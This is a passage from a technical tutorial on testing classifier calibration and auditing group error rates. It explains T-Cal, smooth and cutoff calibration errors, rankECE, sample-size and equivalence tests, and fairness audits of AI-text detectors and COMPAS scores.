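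If the stripes are much thinner than the distances between the sampled scores, each sampled claim falls in a stripe of its own. Its label then looks like an independent draw with a 60% chance of being positive, exactly as in the calibrated population. A test that raises a false alarm in 5% of samples from the calibrated population will therefore detect the striped population only about 5% of the time. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because for any sample size there are populations with stripes thin enough to have the same effect.

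Lee and colleagues proved a version of this for true frequencies that vary continuously with the score. For any test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and any sample size, there are populations with an ECE of at least 0.1 (an arbitrary value) that the test fails to flag as miscalibrated about 95% of the time.

Estimating calibration error has the same problem. Chatterjee and Barber quote a bound for any classifier whose possible scores include an interval around some value c. For any estimator of the squared ECE and any sample size, there is a population where the estimator's average differs from the true value by at least c(1 − c)/2. The two populations above show why. The squared ECE is 0 in the calibrated one and 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 in the striped one. An estimator that cannot distinguish them has the same average in both, so that average must be off by at least 0.12 in one of them.

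More data still helps, because the stripes in any given population have a fixed width and a large enough sample will reveal them. But the tester doesn't know that width, and so cannot tell whether the sample is large enough.

### What smoothness buys

Real classifiers probably don't alternate rapidly between overestimating and underestimating probabilities as the score increases. Lee and colleagues' test, T-Cal, relies on the assumption that miscalibration changes gradually with the score.

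1. Divide the scores into bins and compute each record's residual, which is its label minus its score.
2. Within each bin, multiply the residuals of every pair of different records and average the products. Add up the bins, weighted by their share of records.
3. Repeat with 2, 4, 8, 16 and more bins. Wide bins are better at detecting errors that vary slowly with the score, and narrow ones at detecting errors that vary quickly.
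4. Simulate what calibration would look like by resampling the scores and drawing a new label for each, with the score as the probability of a positive. Lee and colleagues did this 3,000 times.
5. Report miscalibration if the real statistic is unusually high for any number of bins. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, each number of bins gets only a fraction of it.

Multiplying the residuals (label minus score) of different records in a bin removes the noise bias of binned ECE. If the score is calibrated, every residual averages zero, and so does the product of two independent ones. If positives are consistently more common or consistently rarer than the scores imply across a bin, the products tend to be positive. Lee and colleagues show that a test without this correction can fail. In one simulation with 10,000 records, the uncorrected statistic was lower on average for a miscalibrated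 score than for a calibrated one. The true frequencies were more extreme than the miscalibrated scores, which made the labels less noisy, and this lowered the statistic by more than the miscalibration raised it.

The smallest error that T-Cal can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to n^(−2h/(4h+1)), where n is the number of records and h describes how smooth the miscalibration is. When h is 1, the errors at two scores differ by at most a constant times the distance between the scores. Halving the detectable error then takes 5.7 times as many records, compared with 8 times as many when h is 0.5. For full calibration with ten classes and h equal to 1, it takes about 90 times as many. Lee and colleagues proved that no test can improve on these rates. T-Cal can also be used when h is unknown, which increases the detectable error by only a small logarithmic factor.

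In simulations where the calibration error alternated rapidly between positive and negative, a version of T-Cal with the right h missed the error less often than either binned ECE with a fixed number of bins or a test of calibration slope and intercept. The other two methods did no better with 10,000 records than with 2,000, because the positive and negative errors cancelled out.

Lee and colleagues also tested nine image classifiers. T-Cal rejected calibration for all nine before any correction. After correction, a lower binned ECE did not always lead to a better test result. For MobileNet-v2, tested on 8,000 images, T-Cal rejected one corrected version with a binned ECE of 1.69% but not another with 1.76%. Ranking models by such small differences in binned ECE is therefore not very informative.

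T-Cal's power depends on the smoothness assumption, but its false-alarm rate does not. The assumption is hard to check on real data, and Lee and colleagues expect it to fail badly for some models, such as decision trees and random forests trained on discrete inputs.

### Distance to calibration

Another response to the impossibility results is to measure something other than ECE. In 2023 Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran proposed the distance to calibration, the smallest average change to the scores that would make them perfectly calibrated. Suppose 75% of claims contain errors, and the software gives 0.749 to every claim with an error and 0.751 to every other claim. The ECE is 0.376, because the actual error rates at those two scores are 100% and 0%. But changing every score to 0.75 would make them calibrated, so the distance to calibration is at most 0.001.

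Computing the exact distance from a score to the nearest perfectly calibrated one means searching over all the ways to divide the possible inputs into groups, because each perfectly calibrated score corresponds to one such division, with every input scored at its group's share of positives. Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, proved that this computation is NP-hard in general, even when the whole population is known. It is feasible when all inputs are equally common and each input always has the same label. Approximating the distance within a fixed error takes polynomial time, although the exponent grows as the permitted error shrinks. Estimating the distance from samples requires a number of records that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs.

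The distance to calibration also depends on the inputs, so a tester who has only scores and labels cannot determine it. The usual substitute is the lower distance to calibration, the smallest distance compatible with the joint distribution of scores and labels. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler proof that this lower distance is always within a factor of two of the smooth calibration error, which is easy to compute.

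The smooth calibration error is the largest possible average of

w(score) × (label − score),

where w is a weight between −1 and 1 that may change by no more than the score does. Without that last restriction, the largest average would be the ECE, reached by giving weight 1 to scores that are too low and −1 to scores that are too high. The restriction prevents w from switching sign quickly, so errors that alternate over short distances mostly cancel. For the scores of 0.749 and 0.751, the two weights can differ by at most 0.002, and the smooth calibration error is only 0.0009.

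To compute the smooth calibration error from a sample, the tester gives each record a weight between −1 and 1, and the weights of neighbouring records may differ by no more than their scores do. The tester then multiplies each record's weight by its outcome minus its score, and finds the weights that make the average of these products largest. This is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of records.

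Suppose a test must distinguish a calibrated score from one whose lower distance to calibration is at least ε, and must be right at least two thirds of the time in either case. With n records, the smallest ε for which any test can do this is proportional to 1/√n, and a test using the smooth calibration error achieves it. For binned versions of ECE, the corresponding test needs at least about ε^(−2.5) records. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 thus takes 100 times as many records with the smooth calibration error and at least 316 times as many with binned ECE. This comparison is inexact because the same ε is a different amount of miscalibration on each measure.

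### Testable or useful for decisions

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that a measure of calibration should be both. A measure is testable if a finite sample gives a reliable estimate of it whatever the population. It is actionable if a low value guarantees that people who treat the scores as probabilities will make good decisions.

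ECE is actionable. Suppose an agency investigates every claim that scores at least t, which makes sense if a false positive has a loss of t and a false negative has a loss of 1 − t. Rossellini and colleagues show that no other decision rule based on the same scores could reduce the average loss by more than the ECE. But ECE is not testable. They also prove that any method that guarantees a low ECE for every population must, when labels are noisy, usually produce a score that takes at most n² distinct values on most cases. This rules out a guarantee for common corrections such as logistic regression on the score, which give continuous outputs.

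The distance to calibration is testable up to the approximations above, but not actionable. With the scores of 0.749 and 0.751 and a threshold of 0.75, the agency would investigate every correct claim and none with an error. The average loss would be 0.375, although the opposite rule would have zero loss. Rossellini and colleagues use this kind of example to argue against the measure. Błasiok and colleagues had used a similar one to argue for it, because they think a measure should not jump from 0 to 0.376 when a few scores move by a thousandth. The choice between these views depends on whether anyone will apply a sharp threshold to the score.

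Gopalan and colleagues show that a decision-maker can regain some protection by adding a little random noise to the scores before applying the threshold. This limits the excess loss, with a bound that shrinks as the smooth calibration error shrinks.

### Cutoff calibration error

Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure that lies between the two, the cutoff calibration error. For each interval of scores, they average (label − score) over all records, counting records outside the interval as zero. The error is the largest absolute value of these averages. The table compares it with the other measures in three populations. In the third population, scores are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, and the true frequency alternates between 0.2 above and 0.2 below the score over 100 cycles.

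| Population | ECE | Cutoff error | Smooth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, scored 0.3 or 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Scores of 0.749 and 0.751 | 0.376 | 0.188 | 0.0009 |
| 100 rapid cycles | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |

The measures agree when all the errors have the same sign. The cutoff error also detects the harmful threshold at 0.75, because an interval can end between 0.749 and 0.751. Errors that alternate rapidly between positive and negative almost cancel out in the cutoff error, which makes it testable.

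The cutoff error gives a narrower guarantee for decisions than ECE does, because it covers only monotone remappings of the scores, which never reverse their order. No such remapping can reduce the average loss by more than twice the cutoff error. Rossellini and colleagues consider this restriction natural, since nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain was between 20% and 50%. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) works out which other families of remappings allow a testable guarantee. Families that cross any threshold only a limited number of times allow one, but smooth remappings do not, because a smooth curve can still cross a threshold any number of times with tiny wiggles.

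With 95% probability, the cutoff error estimated from n records is within 22.4/√n of the true value. For 10,000 records that is 0.22, which is too wide to be very useful. But the bound holds for every possible population, and typical noise is far smaller. If the variance of the labels is 0.16, as in the earlier calculations, a calibrated score has an average estimated cutoff error of about 0.006 with 10,000 records, from noise alone. A tester can simulate this noise as T-Cal does.

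### Comparing neighbours with rankECE

Chatterjee and Barber avoid bins altogether. Their measure, rankECE, sorts the records by score, multiplies each residual by the next one, adds up the products and divides by n:

rankECE = (1/n) × Σ (Y₍ᵢ₎ − R₍ᵢ₎)(Y₍ᵢ₊₁₎ − R₍ᵢ₊₁₎).

Neighbouring records have nearly the same score, so their labels can be treated as two labels for one score. For the ten checked claims from the newer software, the residuals begin −0.05, −0.10, 0.85, −0.30, and the nine products of neighbouring residuals add up to −0.74. The rankECE is −0.074, and a negative value gives no sign of miscalibration.

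In any population, the average rankECE is between 0 and the squared ECE. It falls short of the squared ECE by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the sum of all the rises and falls in the true error as the score goes from 0 to 1. In the population with 100 rapid cycles, V is at most 80, so with 10,000 records the average rankECE is between 0.032 and the true squared ECE of 0.040. The cutoff error barely detects the problem in this population. If the cycles were much narrower than the gaps between the records' scores, rankECE would fail to detect them too, as the impossibility results imply.

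If the score is calibrated, rankECE is approximately normal in large samples, which makes a test possible. The tester multiplies rankECE by √n, divides by the square root of the average of R²(1 − R)², and rejects calibration at the 5% level if the result exceeds 1.645. The result for the ten claims is −1.25, but this only illustrates the arithmetic, because ten records are too few for the approximation. Chatterjee and Barber also give a less powerful version with a guaranteed false-alarm rate at any sample size. In their simulations, the large-sample test had about as much power as the stronger of two kernel-based tests. It ran roughly 100 times faster with 100 records and more than 2,000 times faster with 500.

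Such fine resolution makes rankECE noisy. With a label variance of 0.16 and 10,000 records, the large-sample test rejects when rankECE exceeds 0.0026, or a root squared ECE of about 0.05. A single pass of T-Cal with 39 bins, the number its formula gives for this sample size when h is 1, would reject at a root squared ECE of about 0.015. T-Cal is therefore better for errors that vary slowly, while rankECE is useful when the tester does not know how quickly they vary.

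A low rankECE also limits how much a monotone remapping of the scores could improve decisions. The improvement is at most the square root of rankECE + 16/n, where rankECE is averaged over samples.

### Rounding scores before deciding

Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) wanted a guarantee against every remapping, not only monotone ones. Swap regret is the most that a decision-maker could have gained by consistently replacing each action with another, for example by leaving alone every claim that they investigated. Their paper, *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, shows that no measure can both limit this regret for people who act on the exact score and approach zero in large samples from a calibrated population. It proposes that decision-makers round the score first, so that many cases share a value and a sample can show how often the predicted outcome occurs at each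 value.

Their measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, randomly rounds each score to one of the two nearest multiples of 1/m, with probabilities that keep its average unchanged. It then measures how much the remaining miscalibration can harm decisions, ignoring errors smaller than the rounding step. The value of m is set to balance this harm against the size of the step. If the measure equals 0.03, then m is 64, and someone who rounds scores to the nearest 64ths in this way has a swap regret of at most 0.12, on a scale where the best and worst outcomes differ by 1. Coarse rounding mostly erases the difference between the scores of 0.749 and 0.751 that made the threshold so harmful.

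The new measure's estimation error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of records. Binned ECE can give the same kind of guarantee to people who round, but its error shrinks only as n^(−1/3). The smooth calibration error gives the guarantee only after taking a square root, which slows the rate to n^(−1/4). Cutting the estimation error to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many records with the new measure, 1,000 times with binned ECE and 10,000 times with the smooth error. In experiments by Bairaktari and colleagues, the cutoff error stopped tracking swap regret when the best correction was not monotone, but the new measure still tracked it. The guarantee holds only if people round, and an agency whose software applies a fixed threshold may not.

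### What a rejection or a non-rejection means

A rejection means that the data would be surprising if the score were perfectly calibrated, but the error may be too small to matter. A classifier trained on finite data is unlikely to be perfectly calibrated, so almost any score will be rejected once the audit set is large enough. With 40,000 images, T-Cal rejected a corrected classifier whose binned ECE was 0.63%. A tester who rejects should therefore also report the size of the error. On average, rankECE does not overestimate the squared ECE, so subtracting a margin for noise from it gives a lower bound on the squared ECE that very probably holds.

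The tester can also allow for slight miscalibration in the null hypothesis. Hu and colleagues describe a test that passes scores within a small distance of calibration and fails those at least four times as far away. With sufficient data, the smooth calibration error is enough to run this test, and a slower algorithm can narrow the gap between the passing and failing distances.

A non-rejection means only that the test found no significant evidence of miscalibration. Lee and colleagues suggest that people may then use the classifier as if it were calibrated until contrary evidence appears. That is reasonable only if the test had enough power, and tests on small groups have less. With a label variance of 0.16, the large-sample rankECE test misses a root squared ECE of 0.09 about half the time in a group of 1,000 claims, and one of 0.14 about half the time in a group of 200. A tester can estimate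 the power of any of these tests by keeping the scores in the audit set, repeatedly drawing labels from a specified miscalibrated pattern, and counting how often the test rejects. If it rejects often, a non-rejection on the real labels is evidence against errors of that size and shape, but not against errors that vary faster with the score.

To show that the error is small, a test must presume that it is large until the data show otherwise. For the cutoff error, Rossellini and colleagues do this by approving a score only if its estimated error plus a margin for noise is below the tolerance. At 95% confidence and a tolerance of 0.05, their proven margin requires about 200,000 records even when the estimate is zero. A sample can put a lower bound on ECE, but no sample size is enough to show that ECE is small unless the score takes few values or the tester assumes a limit on how quickly the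 error varies.

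## How are error rates compared between groups, and how much data does it take?

Group error rates are easier to estimate than calibration. Calibration depends on the outcome rate at each score, and a classifier may give almost every case its own score. A false positive rate (FPR) is a single proportion, so any random sample gives some information about it. Estimating error rates can still take a lot of data, because each one uses only some of the records.

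Suppose a tester draws n records at random from one group, and a share d of the group counts towards a rate r. About nd of the sampled records then count towards the rate. Each has a yes-or-no outcome with variance r(1 − r), so the variance of the estimated rate is about r(1 − r)/(nd).

| Rate | Who counts | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | everyone | SR(1 − SR)/n |
| FPR | people with a negative label | FPR(1 − FPR)/(n × (1 − base rate)) |
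| FNR | people with a positive label | FNR(1 − FNR)/(n × base rate) |
| PPV | people with a positive decision | PPV(1 − PPV)/(n × selection rate) |

The estimated gap is the difference between the two groups' observed rates. If the tester samples the groups independently, the variance of the estimated gap is the sum of the two rates' variances, and its square root is the standard error. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Suppose the benefits agency checks 200 randomly chosen claims from each group, and the observed rates equal the true ones.

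| Rate | Claims that count, A and B | Gap, B minus A (points) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 200 and 200 | 50 | ±8 |
| FPR | 140 and 100 | 46 | ±11 |
| FNR | 60 and 100 | −40 | ±14 |
| PPV | 50 and 150 | 0 | ±16 |

The first three gaps are far too large to be noise. The PPV gap is zero in this sample, but the data are also compatible with a true gap of 15 points in either direction, because only 50 of group A's claims count towards its PPV.

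Some testers compute a separate interval for each group and report a gap only if the intervals don't overlap. This misses real gaps. When both groups have the same standard error, the intervals separate only if the observed gap is about 1.4 times as large as a direct test of the difference requires.

### How many records a test needs

A two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate reports a gap when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.80 in total. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for the number of people who count in each group gives

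m = 2.80² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / gap².

Detecting a false positive rate of 15% in one group against 10% in the other takes about 683 people with negative labels per group, from 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.09)/0.05². Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many people.

Many more records are needed if one group is rare. Suppose the smaller group makes up 2% of cases and has a base rate of 30%. Only 1.4% of randomly drawn records then come from that group and have a negative label, so finding 683 of them takes about 49,000 records. Finding 683 with a positive label, to compare FNRs of the same size, takes about 114,000.

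The figure of 49,000 is somewhat pessimistic. If the larger group's base rate is also 30%, a random sample of that size would also include more than 33,000 people with negative labels from that group, so almost all the noise would come from the smaller group. If we account for this and assume that the smaller group has the higher FPR, about 29,000 records are enough.

*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* adapts the formula to tests of whether a gap exceeds a tolerance by replacing the gap in the denominator with the gap minus the tolerance. If the agency tolerates a difference of 2 points and the true gap is 5 points, it needs about 1,900 people with negative labels per group, instead of 683, to show that the gap exceeds the tolerance.

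The tester has to guess the rates in advance, from a small pilot study, an earlier audit or the training data. The tutorial works through a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000, and compares its results for white and Black people. It takes 855 records in total to detect the 9-point gap in selection rates, 1,379 to detect the 11-point gap in true positive rates, and 6,540 to detect the 3-point gap in false positive rates. An audit set large enough for one criterion can therefore be too small for another.

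Measuring a gap precisely takes more data than detecting it. In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) simulated a classifier with true positive rates of 95% and 90% in two groups. The smaller group made up 20% of the records, and 20% of each group had positive labels. They needed at least 96,000 labelled records for a 95% chance that the estimated gap would be within 1 point of the true 5 points. By the formula above, about 8,000 would be enough to detect the gap with 80% power, if the smaller group has the lower rate. On real datasets with 50 to 200 labels, their estimates were often two or three times as large as the true gap, and many had the wrong sign.

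### Sampling the groups separately

Stratified sampling means drawing a separate random sample from each group. If 70% of each group has a negative label, finding 683 people with negative labels in each group takes about 980 records per group, or 1,950 in total, about a fifteenth of the 29,000 needed with simple random sampling. The tester must know people's groups before choosing whose labels to collect, so the method is useful when groups are on file but each label requires an investigation. To estimate rates for the whole population, the tester then has to weight each group by its true share of the population.

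The most efficient way to divide a sample between groups is Neyman allocation, which makes each group's sample proportional to the standard deviation that one record contributes to the estimate. For the FPRs of 15% and 10%, it gives the first group 54% of the sample and needs less than 1% fewer records than an equal split. The saving is larger when the groups' standard deviations differ more. For the FNR in the benefits example, about 68% of the checked claims should come from group A, because it has both a lower base rate and an FNR close to one half. This allocation needs about 12% fewer claims than an equal split to reach the same precision.

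A tester can also reduce noise when each case exists in two versions, such as a text before and after editing. Comparing the two versions of each case removes the differences between cases from the comparison.

### AI-text detectors and non-native writers

These calculations apply, for example, to AI-text detectors, which are classifiers whose positive label means that a language model wrote the text. A false positive is therefore a human-written text wrongly labeled as AI-written. Estimating the FPR requires only human-written texts, and texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are a convenient source.

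The best-known comparison is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 88 essays by US eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The average FPR was 61.2% for the TOEFL essays and 5.2% for the US ones.

The detectors' 637 decisions about the TOEFL essays were not independent. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays, for example, so the precision of the estimated gap depends mainly on the number of essays. For a single detector with these two rates, the gap of 56 points would have a 95% interval from about 45 to 67. The interval for the average of seven detectors is no wider, so chance in the sampling of essays does not explain the gap.

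The interval does not account for other differences between the two sets of essays, including the writers' ages, topics and reasons for writing. Liang and colleagues called their samples relatively small and noted that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

They attributed the gap to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Many detectors treat predictable text as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower vocabulary. When ChatGPT rewrote the TOEFL essays with word choices closer to a native speaker's, their average FPR fell to 11.8%. When it simplified the US essays, their average FPR rose to 56.7%. Both changes fit the explanation, but flagging an essay that ChatGPT has rewritten is not clearly an error, because the essay is no longer purely human.

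Later work has often found a gap too. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (2025) compared GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT on scholarly abstracts and found that their errors fell disproportionately on non-native speakers and certain disciplines. According to *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), audits repeatedly find higher FPRs for non-native authors. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a test of sixteen detectors with the same result for learners' essays, but argues that part of the gap may come from the conditions in which learners usually write, since exam essays have a formal style and a rigid template whoever writes them.

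To separate style from authorship, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers with versions revised by professional editors between 2018 and 2025. On the unedited manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the FPRs of 13 publicly available detectors ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. Editing lowered MAGE's FPR from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%. The study included no native writers, so it measures the effect of editing, not a gap between groups. The data came from a commercial editing service that employs one of the three researchers.

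Some commercial detectors have much lower error rates. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low FPRs for GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT. GPTZero's FPR rose about tenfold with "mixed" verdicts counted as flags and a lower confidence threshold. The FPRs were higher per applicant than per essay because each applicant submits several essays. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of essays and its errors are independent, 4.9% of honest applicants with five essays will have at least one flagged. A tester should therefore measure error rates per essay or per applicant, depending on how an institution will use the result.

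### Why "no significant gap" does not mean equality

In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) repeated the comparison in Czech and found no systematic bias against non-native writers in three types of detector. Grammar errors made the non-native writers' essays less predictable to a language model than the native writers' essays. The simplest detector, which classifies texts by the words they contain, gave these results on human-written essays.

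| Essays per group | FPR, non-native | FPR, native | Gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 8.7% | 6.2% | 2.5 | −1 to 6 |
| 29 (advanced writers) | 24.1% | 24.1% | 0 | −22 to 22 |

Neither gap is statistically significant. The larger sample makes a gap of more than about 6 points implausible, but the smaller one is compatible with a gap of 20 points in either direction. The smaller sample is therefore weaker evidence of equality, even though its two observed rates are identical.

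As in tests of calibration, very large samples can make differences statistically significant even when they are too small to matter in practice. In the data from Park and colleagues, editing raised one detector's FPR from 0.2% to 0.3%, a statistically significant change that would rarely matter to a writer.

Both problems come from using a gap of exactly zero as the null hypothesis, which *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes as the usual practice. A tester who states a tolerance can choose a null hypothesis that matches the purpose of the test.

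| Null hypothesis | What a rejection supports | Result when data are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is zero | There is some gap | Usually no finding |
| The gap is at most the tolerance | The gap is too large | Usually no finding |
| The gap is at least the tolerance | The gap is acceptably small | Usually no certificate |

The third version is called an equivalence test. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends it because a model passes only if the data provide positive evidence that the gap is within the tolerance. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. One tests whether the gap could be as high as the tolerance, and the other whether it could be as far below zero. The classifier passes if both tests reject, which happens exactly when the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely within the tolerance. (The interval is 90% because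 each test uses 5% on one side.)

For the 450 Czech essays per group, the 90% interval runs from about −0.4 to 5.3 points, so the detector would pass with a tolerance of 6 points but not 5. For the 29 advanced essays per group, it would pass only with a tolerance of at least about 19 points.

An equivalence test needs about as much data as an ordinary test if the groups are equal. With a tolerance of 5 points, a classifier with an FPR of 10% in both groups needs about 617 people with negative labels per group to pass 80% of the time. If the true rates are 12% and 10%, it needs about 1,340 per group, because the gap is closer to the tolerance. Developers have little reason to collect more data for an ordinary test, since a small sample will probably show no significant gap, but those with an acceptable classifier gain from collecting more for an equivalence test.

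*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* suggests the second null hypothesis for external auditors, who want to show that a model is unfair, and the third for internal auditors, who want to show that it is fair. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, distinguish tests that avoid false accusations from early-warning tests that avoid missed violations. With a moderate amount of data, a classifier may neither fail the second kind of test in the table nor pass the third. The tester should decide beforehand what to do in that case, such as collect more labels or delay release.

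### Small groups

The interval formula is unreliable when a group has few errors. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human-written texts and reported a "zero false positive rate" because neither flagged any. The formula gives a margin of zero here, since r(1 − r) is 0 when r is 0. But a detector with a true FPR of 1% would have a 13% chance of flagging none of the 200 texts.

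An exact interval avoids the approximation by using the binomial distribution directly. It contains every error rate that would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one, in the same direction, at least 2.5% of the time. For 0 errors in 200, it runs from 0 to 1.8%. At a rate of 1.8%, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 180. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher-education think tank HEPI, mentions a study with no false positives among 160 student assignments. The upper limit for that result is 2.3%. HEPI adds that the FPR varies widely with the tool, the sample and the settings.

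Groups become small quickly when a tester combines attributes, such as age, sex and ethnicity. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) propose a test for a gap in selection rates between a group and everyone else. The test uses the normal approximation if at least 30 people inside the group and 30 outside it received each decision, and Bayesian inference otherwise. The Bayesian method starts with a prior distribution that treats all combinations of rates as equally likely, updates it with the data, and draws many values of the gap from the updated distribution. It reports a violation if the central 95% of these values excludes zero.

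Ferrara and colleagues also calculated how small a group can be before the test has no power. If a lender refuses 90% of all applicants, the smallest group in which the test can detect a disadvantage has 35 members, all of whom must be refused, because 35 people chosen at random would all be refused about 2.5% of the time. With a refusal rate of 50%, a group of ten is enough, but at least nine must be refused. When a group is too small for the test to detect a disadvantage, a negative result is not evidence that there is none.

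Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a fixed limit of 10 points on COMPAS reoffending data and census income data. The fixed limit flagged some small groups whose gaps could easily have been noise. It also passed a large group with a smaller but statistically significant gap, which they count as a miss. Their null hypothesis is a gap of zero, so calling this a miss assumes that every gap matters, however small.

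Unlabelled records can sometimes make up for a shortage of labels. If a score is calibrated within groups, it can be used to calculate the expected number of errors without checking any claims. In group A of the benefits example, the 250 investigated claims score 0.6, so about 40% of them, or 100, should be correct. Of the 750 claims that score 0.2, about 600 should be correct. The estimated FPR is therefore 100/700, or 14.3%, which is the true value.

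The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the scores are calibrated. With the software that prints 0.3 and 0.9 instead, the same calculation gives 25/550, or 4.5%. Ji and colleagues therefore use the available labels to fit a three-parameter curve that corrects the scores in each group, then apply it to the unlabelled records. Their model assumes that the groups' curves are related, so labels from the other groups help estimate the curve for a group with few labels. It also includes the uncertainty about the curves in the uncertainty of the estimated gap.

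In their experiments, this reduced the estimation error substantially, even with very few labels. They proved that the error in the expected accuracy gap is at most the sum of the two groups' remaining average calibration errors, a limit that more unlabelled data does not reduce. If the true curve for a small group has an unusual shape, or its few labelled cases are unrepresentative, the estimate can be precise but wrong.

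### Many groups

*BAID* (2025), a benchmark, compares AI-text detectors along seven dimensions, including age, dialect and political leaning. The more groups a tester compares, the larger the biggest observed gap in error rates is likely to be, even if the true rates are equal. Suppose every group has a true FPR of 10% and 200 people with negative labels. The average difference between the highest and lowest observed FPR is about 2.4 percentage points with two groups, 6.5 with ten and 9.5 with fifty.

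*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that several common summaries of the differences between groups are too high on average for this reason. It warns that developers may sacrifice accuracy to remove differences that are partly noise. To correct one summary, the variance of the rates across groups, the tester subtracts the average sampling variance of the groups' rates and reports zero if the result is negative. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) traces this correction to work on combining medical and other studies, where the same problem arises. It adds that the overestimate depends on how the tester divides people into groups, so uncorrected figures from different groupings are not comparable.

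Testing each group separately leads to false alarms. With fifty independent tests at the 5% level, a fair classifier triggers 2.5 false alarms on average, and at least one 92% of the time. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With fifty groups, each test then needs about 2.2 times as much data for the same power.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed a method that compares each group's error rate with a target, such as the population average. It accounts for how groups overlap and produces bounds on the differences that hold for all groups at once.

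1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit set, with replacement, so that some records appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recompute every group's difference from the target, and scale its change from the original estimate to allow for the size of the group.
3. Record only the largest scaled change across all groups.
4. Repeat this many times (500 in their simulations), find the value that 95% of these largest changes do not exceed, and convert it into a margin for each group.

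Step 3 keeps the worst case among all the groups, so the margins are wide enough to cover all of them together. When groups share many records, as women under 25 and women of all ages do, their errors tend to move together, so the method needs a smaller correction than Bonferroni. The guarantee applies to large samples. In one simulation with a target of 90%, all the bounds held in 84% of trials with 100 records and 88% of trials with 1,600.

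Cherian and Candès accept a weaker guarantee when the goal is to find groups that a classifier may harm, because wrongly flagging a group does less damage than wrongly certifying one. They limit the false discovery rate, the average share of flags that are wrong, with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Each group has a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the group's gap were exactly at the tolerance. The procedure ranks the groups from smallest p-value to largest and compares each p-value with a threshold. With fifty groups and a limit of 10%, the threshold is 0.002 for the smallest p-value, 0.004 for the second smallest, and so on. The procedure flags every group up to and including the last one whose p-value is below its threshold.

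Cherian and Candès applied both methods to records of 6,781 defendants with COMPAS scores. ProPublica had obtained the records in 2016 and reported a higher false positive rate (FPR) for Black defendants. Cherian and Candès looked for combinations of race, sex and age group with an FPR at least 5 percentage points above average, and limited the false discovery rate to 10%. The procedure flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among Black defendants, they traced the disparity mainly to the younger ones.

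Among defendants whom COMPAS rated as high-risk, the share who reoffended (the PPV) was at least 1.87 points higher for Black than for white defendants, with 90% confidence. This supports the claim by COMPAS's developer that the score's PPV was no lower for Black defendants. The procedure also flagged three overlapping groups that a comparison by race alone would have missed: women, women under 25 and white women under 25. Each had a PPV at least 5 points below average.

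*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids repeated resampling, which is slow for large datasets. To check whether a gap of 3 points is plausible, for example, the method weights the records as equally as possible while making the weighted gap exactly 3 points. The more the weights have to differ, the less plausible the gap. In simulations, the resulting intervals contained the true gap at a rate closer to the intended one than intervals from resampling did, and the method was several orders of magnitude faster. On the COMPAS data, it found an unusually high rate of positive predictions for Black men under 25 and an unusually low rate for white women. These are differences in selection rates, so by themselves they do not show that the predictions were wrong more often.

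The method also issues a "certificate of fairness" whenever a gap of zero is compatible with the data, but a non-significant gap does not show that the error rates are equal. If a detector wrongly flagged 7 of 29 essays in one group and 13 of 29 in another, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −3 to 45 points, and the detector would pass because the interval contains zero. To certify many groups, a tester should instead compute intervals that hold for all the groups at once and require every interval to lie within the tolerance.

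## Can one classifier satisfy every criterion at once?

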